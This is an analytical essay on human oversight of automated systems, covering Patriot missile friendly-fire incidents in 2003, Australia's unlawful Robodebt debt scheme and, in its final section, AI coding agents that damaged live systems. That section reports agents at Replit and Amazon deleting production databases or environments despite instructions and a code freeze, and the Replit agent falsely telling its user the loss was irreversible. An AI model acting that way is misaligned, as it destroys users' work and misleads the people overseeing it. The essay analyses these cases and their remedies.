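The crew of a Patriot battery, which defends American troops against missiles and aircraft, may have a minute or less to decide whether to fire, while the California DMV can take weeks to decide whether Waymo's cars may return to the freeways. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people aboard the two aircraft. After the first loss, commanders took launchers off ready status so that a person would have to act before another missile could be fired. The F/A-18 was shot down after someone gave an order, apparently without realising that it would fire the missiles.

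### How the software classifies a target

A battery has a radar, several launchers and a control station where two operators watch screens. The software tracks each object the radar detects and displays a symbol for its type, such as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, explains that the classification depends on how the object flies, where it came from and whether it is following the rules for that airspace. The battery also has an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which can send a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. An answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence could mean either an enemy or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment.

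Somebody has to decide how closely an object must match a missile's profile before the software classifies it as a missile. With a narrow profile, the software will miss a real missile that flies a little slower than expected or approaches from an unusual angle. Broadening the profile catches more missiles but also causes the software to mistake more friendly aircraft for missiles.

In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery can't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so an operator who hesitates permits the shot. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, complains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode is mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators can influence what the software does.

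The automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar returns. When the Army first fielded it in 1984, official guidance was not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud missiles arrived too fast for operators to control each step of an interception.

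The Army had great faith in the automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, although Patriot's record was in dispute. By official figures, it destroyed 79% of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, while a report for Congress put the share below 9%. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers of relying on automation in air defence, but the Army reduced its crews' training and experience.

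### The Tornado: a minute to decide, and little to go on

The Tornado, the second of a pair returning to a base in Kuwait, had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when the Patriot missile hit. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the findings of the RAF's Board of Inquiry, says the battery's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

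The crew checked the IFF and got no answer. An answer would have prevented the shot. The Board concluded that the Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that didn't show on the cockpit instruments. All coalition aircraft also used simpler, unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into the battery's equipment.

The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's path changed, but waiting would have been dangerous if a real missile had been approaching. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little time spent on recognising false alarms.

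The crew fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and disciplined nobody. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, notes that operational tests had already revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had not corrected the problem or covered it in operators' training.

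In the investigation *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a reporter who had been embedded with a Patriot unit, recalls early talk among the soldiers that the two dead airmen were at fault. The airmen came close to being a moral crumple zone, but the Board found that the navigator had not switched off the IFF, either deliberately or by accident.

According to the Board, a human crew had already approved this shot. Requiring human approval would so have changed little by itself. The crew needed evidence about the target that was independent of the software's classification. Their only such check, IFF, could not identify a friendly aircraft whose IFF equipment had failed.

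### Launchers on standby

After the Tornado was lost, batteries put their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that the software could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready status. Commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before any shot.

The software could not fire while the launchers were on standby, but a single order could make them ready and restore all its former authority. Semi-automatic mode would have required an operator to authorise the shot itself, whereas the new arrangement required only a decision to ready the launchers, which an officer might make to save time in case the threat turned out to be real.

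### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission near Karbala, in central Iraq. On the ground, Patriot screens showed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing*, when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile trajectory, which soldiers called a ghost track.

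According to Central Command's summary, described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery then reported a missile, and the battalion's command centre designated it as one. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that it was itself the target. Each report made the others more convincing. But if the interference came from several radars following one aircraft, agreement between batteries was weak evidence, like agreement between two 737 MAX vanes with a shared fault.

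In Hawley's account, the officer directing the battle from the command centre then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare them, but the subordinate batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. As the interceptor approached, its seeker found no ballistic missile and homed in on White's aircraft instead.

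Riggs's unnamed sources describe much the same sequence. They add that the crew could have opened a data page showing whether the target was moving at missile or aircraft speed, but two Patriot missiles had launched before anyone could check it.

The Washington Post's report of the Central Command summary differs from Hawley's account by saying that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command may have been describing the effect of the order instead of its wording. The difference matters because a knowing order to launch would mean that people took a second look and got it wrong, whereas in Hawley's account nobody took one. His version is more detailed, and he worked on the Army's study of the incidents, but the question probably can't be settled because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

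Crews made better decisions with the same equipment on two other occasions. Riggs reports that the second F/A-18 also appeared as a ballistic missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles further south. That battery had more time, and its officers examined the flight data and held their fire despite orders to launch. The next day, the screen of the battery that had shot down White showed fifteen tracks identified as ballistic missiles at once, and the battery lost contact with the command centre. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

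These crews succeeded because they had either extra time or a recent reason for doubt. Requiring a person to approve each shot gives a crew neither. Crews can also distrust the system too much, since one of those fifteen tracks might have been real.

### Why human approval offered so little protection

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack, but the crews in Iraq faced nine missiles in 30 days while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

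There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even a small error rate would make alarms unreliable. If the software had misclassified one flight in 1,000 as a missile, crews would have seen about 41 false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and more than four in five alarms would have been false. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks, although experienced crews may have found many of them easy to dismiss. A battery in Jordan had encountered the problem before the invasion, but nobody passed its experience on to the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

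Hawley puts much of the blame on training. Crews practised what an Army board of inquiry called "rote drills", and completing the drills became the measure of readiness for combat. The skills needed to question the display had also faded. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent twelve years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had atrophied. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training decided to fire at the Tornado, according to a book cited in *Meaning-less Human Control*.

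In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, like Bainbridge, doubts that even well-trained crews can avoid automation complacency. American policy required "positive human control" of such systems, but nobody had clearly defined that term, and in his experience officials would consider the requirement met by "a warm body at the system's control station".

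*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably couldn't have reduced the risk much, since they would still have had very little time or information to overrule the software. It mainly blames the way the Army bought Patriot. Raytheon, the main contractor, developed the software in a fixed sequence of stages that left most testing by soldiers until the end, when changing the design was too expensive.

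The battery that held its fire on 2 April is some evidence against this view, because its officers overruled the system. But they had more time than the crew near Karbala, and they still had to disregard an order. Better training would probably have prevented some mistakes, mostly those where the crew had a useful check available and a few extra seconds to make it.

The Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missiles in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told reporters that he didn't hold the soldiers responsible.

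### When the decision moved to the Air Force

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control over Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. A battery could now engage only when the Air Force specifically authorised it. This was a much stronger restriction than standby, because it required a decision on each shot and gave that decision to the Air Force rather than to the crew that believed it was about to be hit.

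Hawley writes that there is often too little time to obtain the permission the order required before a ballistic missile arrives, so the order in effect "took Patriot out of the fight". Patriot batteries launched no more missiles during the invasion, and, luckily, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that they needed to stop. Patriot caused no further friendly-fire deaths, but since the batteries weren't firing, this doesn't show that the Air Force was better at telling friends from enemies.

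The main argument for automatic fire is that a salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can respond, which Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* gives as the reason fully automatic modes exist. Hawley agrees, despite his criticisms. He thinks that operators who supervise too closely during a mass attack could be overwhelmed, and that trusting the software too little is a danger, as well as trusting it too much.

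Holding fire can also kill. In 1991, a Patriot battery with a timing error in its software failed to intercept a Scud, which hit a barracks in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. Suppose an unintercepted missile would kill five people on average, a friendly aircraft carries two, and the interceptor always hits. Firing then saves lives on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds two in seven, or about 29%, so a crew following that rule would sometimes be right to fire at a target that was probably friendly.

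But this argument holds only if crews have a realistic idea of the odds, and those in Iraq had learned to treat the display as almost certainly right. It is also a much stronger argument for automatic fire in a mass attack than in 2003, when missiles came rarely and many friendly aircraft were flying. Under those conditions, a commander could reasonably use semi-automatic mode and accept a somewhat greater risk from missiles. However, the commander must choose the mode before knowing whether a mass attack is coming.

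### Remedies, and whether they would have worked

The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system, giving operators more control and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft. British investigators wanted closer airspace coordination because the Tornado had followed the published procedures for returning to base. Those procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were. The two shootdowns had different causes, so few of the remedies would clearly have prevented both.

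| Remedy | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable IFF | Would have prevented the shot | Uncertain, because the software was tracking a missile that didn't exist |
| Tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles | Would probably have helped | No help, because the software reported a ballistic missile |
| An operator must authorise each shot | Little help, because the crew did decide to fire | Would have given the crew a chance to check the data |
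| Better links to headquarters | Would probably have helped | Little help, because the command centre made the same mistake |
| Air Force approval for each shot | Likely to help, but slow | Likely to help, but slow |

Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles, which leave the least time for human decisions, protects friendly aircraft only if the software classifies targets correctly. The batteries near Karbala already had this limit, and it failed because the software had wrongly reported a ballistic missile. A safe corridor into which batteries could not fire automatically would be more robust, because it would depend on the target's location instead of its classification. However, an enemy missile might fly through the corridor.

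The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists the changes the Army made: satellite radio links for battalion command centres, better software for identifying and classifying objects, and revised procedures. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft's IFF be checked with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn the crew of every type of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out these recommendations.

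Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepted that the system is not always right. The Army added oversight of decisions to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators how to question a classification. But it did not substantially lengthen the training, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hawley wrote in January 2017 that the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots.

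There is little public evidence of how well these changes worked. The Army emphasises in its statement that Patriot destroyed all nine of the Iraqi missiles it engaged, but that figure leaves out false alarms. Two of the eleven targets Patriot fired at were friendly aircraft. The statement gives no comparable figure for the improved system, and the Defense Science Board's full report is classified. The most direct evidence comes from Hawley, who reported that incidents like those of 2003 still happened during operational tests of later software, particularly when events departed from the script and operators met situations they had not trained for.

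The same confusion has since occurred at sea with a different weapon. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how, in December 2024, the crew of an American warship mistook a US Navy jet for a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels and shot it down. The incident shows that extra time helps only if someone uses it, though it doesn't test the Patriot reforms. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, investigators found that for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer on watch gave no order to stop firing.

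## Australia's Robodebt: adjustments that kept an unlawful system running

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments that ran from 2015 to 2019, mostly applied its central rule as intended, but the rule had no basis in law. Most of the failures described so far began instead with bad information, such as a faulty sensor reading or a false radar track, which a better-informed person might have caught. For almost three years after the public learned that Robodebt was producing false debts, the government kept the rule and improved the letters, the website and the staff support.

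### How averaging turned a correct claim into a debt

The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme through Centrelink, which pays social security benefits. By law, a benefit depends on what the recipient earns in each fortnight, so that people get help when they are earning little or nothing. But employers reported earnings to the tax office as a total for a longer period, often the whole financial year.

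DHS compared those totals with what recipients had declared. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the overview of a 2023 report by a Royal Commission, or public inquiry, which described the next steps. The system prompted the recipient to explain any mismatch online. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain it or agreed that the total was right, the system spread the total evenly over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. It then recalculated the benefit as if the recipient had earned that average every fortnight.

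A hypothetical worker earns $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second. The worker claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight only while out of work, and correctly declares no earnings for those fortnights. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200 a fortnight, and the employer reported the whole year as the period of work.

| Invented figures, per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
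|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | None claimed | $500 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None claimed | $100 |

The recalculation shows an overpayment of $400 in each of the last 13 fortnights, or $5,200 in total, although the worker owes nothing. A 10% "recovery fee", which DHS added to many debts, brings the demand to $5,720.

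Someone who earned a steady $1,000 a fortnight all year, and hid it while claiming for 13 fortnights, really would owe $5,200. Both people have the same annual total, so DHS can use it only as a reason to look at the payslips, not to tell the two people apart.

Real cases followed the same pattern. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) describes Ms H, who said she had left a job in November 2010 and then claimed a benefit. The tax data showed her in that job for the whole financial year. DHS demanded $5,874.53, which it later reduced to zero.

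### Fewer staff checks, and a new burden of proof

Before Robodebt, DHS found about 300,000 mismatches a year and investigated the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. A compliance officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, used legal powers to get payroll details from the employer. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement.

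For 2016–17 DHS planned about 783,000 reviews, nearly 40 times as many. It could run that many because it had stopped asking employers for information and left recipients to disprove the averaged figure. Some people needed payslips from five or more years earlier, although DHS's own website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. To push people online, DHS left the compliance team's telephone number out of the letters. Many letters went to old addresses, and when nobody answered, the system used the averaged figure.

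Only about 40% of people made contact in DHS's 2015 pilots, so DHS had reason to expect that averaging would decide most of the remaining cases. It still began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had reviewed. Some people went without food to pay. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who died by suicide after DHS had raised debts against them.

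Officials also had early warning that the method might be unlawful. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A February 2015 briefing told ministers that the law would have to change. The proposal that reached cabinet the next month said no new legislation was necessary. It didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same.

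### The adjustments of early 2017

By January 2017, news outlets were reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, had written to the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, explaining how averaging produced them. A Centrelink employee warned that the system counted some income twice and that staff weren't allowed to check its results against evidence people had already supplied. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the finding that Tudge knew the scheme was issuing inaccurate debt notices, including through averaging.

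The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) says DHS paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements. DHS put the helpline number in its letters, sent them by registered post, added a reminder and tried to phone people who had not completed the online review. It also introduced a manual check and stopped charging the 10% fee automatically in some cases.

Of the lasting changes, only the fee change clearly reduced the system's authority. The others helped people supply better information, which probably prevented some false debts. But if a person still didn't answer, or had no payslips, DHS could treat the average as their real income.

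DHS defended thescheme by saying that the data-matching was the same as before, and that about 20% of the people it contacted turned out to owe nothing, much as under the old process. It objected when critics called this 20% an error rate. It also said that it averaged income only when people had not provided better information. When individuals complained, it replied that it would have used their fortnightly figures if they had entered them.

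A welfare agency can reasonably ask people to explain a mismatch, and Glenn found that the system could calculate a debt accurately if it had the correct fortnightly income. But the 20% figure includes only people who managed to clear themselves. Someone who never saw the letter, or gave up looking for payslips, was counted as a debtor. Averaging is also hard to call a fallback, because it had produced debts for three-quarters of the people reviewed.

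### What the Ombudsman was told, and what he wrote

Richard Glenn was acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about federal agencies, from January to April 2017. His office asked whether averaging was lawful. DSS left out the 2014 advice and sent new in-house legal advice, which said DHS could act on averaged income "as a last resort" but cited no legislation or case law.

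When the Ombudsman's office pressed for any earlier advice, DSS handed it over but said the law no longer needed to change, because DHS had since adjusted the process to let recipients correct the tax data. The proposal had let recipients do this from the start, so it was not a change made to meet the legal objection. Even if it had been, letting people correct a figure would not have made it lawful to use the figure against those who didn't.

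Glenn's report, published in April, was critical in many respects. He found the letters unclear and deficient, and thought it unfair to make people gather evidence from years earlier. DHS accepted all eight of his recommendations, none of which was to stop averaging. They included explaining averaging in the letters, giving more help to vulnerable people and evaluating the system before expanding it.

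Glenn was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS". By that standard, even the invented worker's $5,200 debt is accurate, because it follows correctly from the only income figure DHS has.

The report's own cases suggested that such debts could be far too high. In five of them, DHS first demanded a total of $16,211, but reassessment cut this to $1,210, a fall of 93%. These cases came from people who had complained, who are not a typical sample, so the overall error was probably smaller. But DHS had never estimated how many of its debts were too high, and Glenn suggested that it test a large sample.

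An earlier draft had questioned the scheme's legality, but the final version did not. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT* quotes Glenn's explanation that he "couldn't make a clear determination one way or the other about legality". His staff had found the DSS advice unconvincing. InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that he later told the Royal Commission his doubts should have led him to refer the department to a tribunal.

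DHS resumed the online system after the report. Ministers and officials cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful and appropriate whenever journalists, opposition politicians, welfare groups or academics criticised it.

### Whether the adjustments only restored acceptance

The Royal Commission concluded that the report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy which enabled it to continue" and that the investigation "did more harm than good". The Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017.

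This supports the claim that the early changes made the scheme acceptable again without correcting its decisions, with two reservations. First, the new letters and telephone calls would probably not have been enough by themselves. Ministers also needed an independent official's approval to answer their critics, and the government obtained it partly by deception. Second, many people never accepted the scheme. A Senate committee made adverse findings, and on the day the Ombudsman's report came out, the Australian Greens' *Ombudsman report shows huge flaws remain with automated debt recovery system* (2017) accused the government of "tinkering around the edges" while it continued to average incomes. But the report satisfied the people who could have stopped the scheme, so it continued.

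By late January 2017, the online system had reviewed roughly 131,000 people, and staff had handled about 100,000 cases in an earlier manual phase. The government later refunded some 381,000 people, so probably 150,000 or more of them received their debts after the point at which the Royal Commission thought the scheme should have stopped.

The New Daily (2023) reports that the Royal Commission also thought the scheme would probably have ended if Christian Porter, then the minister for social services, had promptly asked for advice on its legal basis in early 2017. Later events partly support this view. When the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, examined averaging in September 2019, the practice ended within two months. But legal advice did not always lead to action. In August 2018 an outside law firm had told DSS in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible,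 and DSS did not act on the draft or have it completed.

### Redesigns, and the end of averaging

Services Australia (formerly DHS) lists several versions of the scheme, including the Online Compliance Intervention, Employment Income Confirmation, and Check and Update Past Income. The online process worked so badly that DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. In April 2019 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) reported "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. DHS had persuaded the Ombudsman's office not to mention legality in that report either.

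Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, were setting aside individual debts because income averaging alone couldn't prove them. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions. The Department of Human Services (DHS) corrected those debts without appealing and kept averaging other people's income. In 2019, DHS also recalculated a Federal Court applicant's debt to zero, hoping to end her case before a judge could rule on the method.

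The Solicitor-General's advice ruled out that strategy because averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer had reported. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. Shortly afterwards it settled a second case, and the Federal Court declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

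In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose a claim for repayment of the money it had collected. The government then agreed to refund $746 million and cancel the unpaid debts. In all, it wiped $1.751 billion in debts.

| Change | Authority the system lost | Did the averaging fault remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, January 2017 | Online reviews, temporarily | Yes, once they resumed |
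| New letters, reminders and calls, early 2017 | None | Yes |
| Change to the 10% fee, early 2017 | Charging the fee automatically in some cases | Yes |
| The Ombudsman's eight recommendations, April 2017 | None over averaging | Yes |
| Later redesigns and extra staff, to 2019 | None over averaging | Yes |
| Announcement of November 2019 | Raising a debt from averaging alone | Not in new debts based solely on averaging, but old debts stood |
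| Refunds and cancellations, 2020 | The debts already raised wholly or partly by averaging | No |

The November 2019 change was the first hard limit on averaging, and it worked because it removed the faulty rule. DHS could have adopted the same limit in January 2017.

### Could more human review have cured it?

The Royal Commission called the decision to remove human intervention from Robodebt "a key factor in the harm it did", according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. The decision surely increased the scale of the harm, since officers who rang recipients and employers would have caught many false debts before anyone had to pay. But restoring human checks would not necessarily have made the scheme sound.

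From July 2015, before the online system was ready, DHS staff applied the same method by hand to about 100,000 mismatches. If a recipient didn't respond, staff relied on the tax data, as the computer later did. An officer who must follow that rule will produce the same $5,200 debt for the invented worker as the software does.

Later review could also fail. Ms H sent DHS bank statements and an employment contract, but a compliance officer wrongly decided that she had worked the whole year. Ms D asked online for a reassessment of a $2,203 debt and received a text at two the next morning saying that DHS had upheld it. An expert later went through her payslips and cut the debt to $332.

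The successful reviews worked because the reviewer replaced the average with evidence of what the person had earned in each fortnight. This was a different decision, the one the law had required in the first place. Supervision can catch occasional errors in a sound method, but under Robodebt every debt based on averaging alone lacked a lawful basis, even if the amount happened to be right. A reviewer could approve such a debt only by repeating the mistake, which is why a rule of that kind has to end.

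Parliament could have made averaging lawful, but the change would have had to apply retrospectively to benefits paid years earlier, which the Royal Commission expected would meet strong opposition. Even under a new law, averaging would still have attributed income to the invented worker in the second half of the year, when the worker had none.

DHS could have ended averaging and kept data-matching. The computer would still have listed mismatches, but it would have been barred from raising any debt until the employer or the recipient had confirmed the fortnightly figures. The objection was cost. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, most mismatches would have gone unexamined, including some that reflected real overpayments, and most of the promised savings would have disappeared. The package that included Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, and those savings depended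 on skipping the checks that would have made the debts reliable.

### Accountability and compensation up to 2026

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at DHS, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at DSS, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who had approved the proposal's development as a minister and later became prime minister.

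It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions made to it cannot be used as evidence in a criminal trial. By then the other investigations that followed the Royal Commission had also finished. In 2017, Centrelink had taken $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She told reporters that the lack of consequences was "grossly disappointing but not surprising", according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026).

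The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended that agencies that automate decisions explain this in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and make the business rules available to independent experts. It asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems, and proposed a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. Access to the rules would have been particularly useful in Robodebt's case, because a welfare lawyer could have compared averaging with the Social Security Act without waiting for DSS to release its advice.

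Compensation took longer than the refunds. A class action settlement in 2021 paid about $112 million in addition to the refunds. After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, the claimants' lawyers appealed against their own settlement. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judgment approving a new settlement, Beach (2026) refers to ministers' and public servants' "knowledge of or reckless indifference to" the scheme's unlawfulness.

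The new settlement gives about 125,000 people $475 million, an average of $3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion. In September 2026 Parliament passed a law to stop the payments from reducing anyone's benefits. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the money was due before the end of the year.

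## AI coding agents that damaged live systems: approvals and restricted permissions

An AI coding agent works out its own steps for each task, so nobody can check them all in advance. Robodebt applied one written rule to everyone, and a lawyer could have found the fault by reading that rule. The damage a coding agent can do depends mainly on which systems it can reach and whether something stops it in time.

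### Asking an agent not to act, and making it unable to

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands and send instructions to outside services. It often uses the credentials of the person who started it, typically a token, which is a string of characters that works like a password. A service that receives a command with a valid token carries it out, whether a person or a program sent it. If an engineer's token allows its user to delete the company's customer database, an agent using that token can delete it too.

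A company can tell the agent to leave the database alone. The instruction becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next step, and the agent usually follows it. Alternatively, the company can give the agent an access token that doesn't permit deletions. The database then rejects any deletion command, whatever led the agent to send it.

In 2026, an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, "are advisory, not enforcing". A restricted access token sets a hard limit on what an agent can do. A written instruction is weaker than even a supervision requirement, because it relies on the agent to follow it.

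### Replit: a freeze that nothing enforced

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software businesses. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze", a period when nothing was supposed to change. The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to Dhaka Stream.

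The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent could still alter the live data. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces a post in which Lemkin complained that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes" before the deletion.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that reversed changes to both databases and code. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data, but a user who believed the agent might have given up.

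Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company responded by separating development and production databases, adding a planning-only mode and making restoration easier.

With separate databases, the agent works on a development copy and cannot access the production database, which real users depend on. The agent can still ruin the copy, but only some work would be lost. This separation would have prevented Lemkin's loss even if the agent had ignored every instruction. Somebody must still move finished changes into production, and a bad change can get through then.

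In a planning-only mode, the user can discuss changes with the agent without letting it make them. Lemkin had been trying to achieve this by declaring a freeze. The mode protects the user only when it is switched on and the software enforces it. Crane quotes a staff member at Cursor, a rival coding tool, who acknowledged "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement" in December 2025, after an agent had deleted files and shut down running programs.

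Making systems easier to restore doesn't reduce the agent's authority. It makes mistakes less harmful, and in Lemkin's case an existing rollback feature helped more than any instruction did. But restoring a system can't take back an email the agent has sent or private data it has published.

### Amazon: an engineer's permissions in an agent's hands

In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times linked it to Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, the interruption lasted 13 hours, and the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

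Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role configured with the wrong permissions. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it.

According to the newspaper's account, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions. The engineer hadn't needed a second person's approval, which Amazon would normally require. Amazon replied that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

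These accounts are compatible, because the role made the deletion possible and the agent chose to carry it out. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same role could have made the same mistake. But an engineer who knows what a live service is for may be less likely to delete it to fix something else. Calling the event user error also blames the engineer and protects the reputation of Amazon's own product, much as Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone would predict.

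Amazon said it had introduced numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. Peer review adds supervision, but Amazon's own diagnosis implies that the agent needed a hard limit in the form of a narrower role. Some of the safeguards Amazon didn't describe may impose one. Reviewing access is still a better use of a colleague's attention than reviewing every command, since one decision about access can govern thousands of later actions.

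A second dispute arose in March 2026, after Amazon's shopping site failed for nearly six hours. The Financial Times reported in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had written that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI.

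According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and the earlier one listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. Amazon deleted that reference before the meeting. It may have been correcting a mistake or avoiding embarrassment. It's unclear whether the sign-off rule ever took effect.

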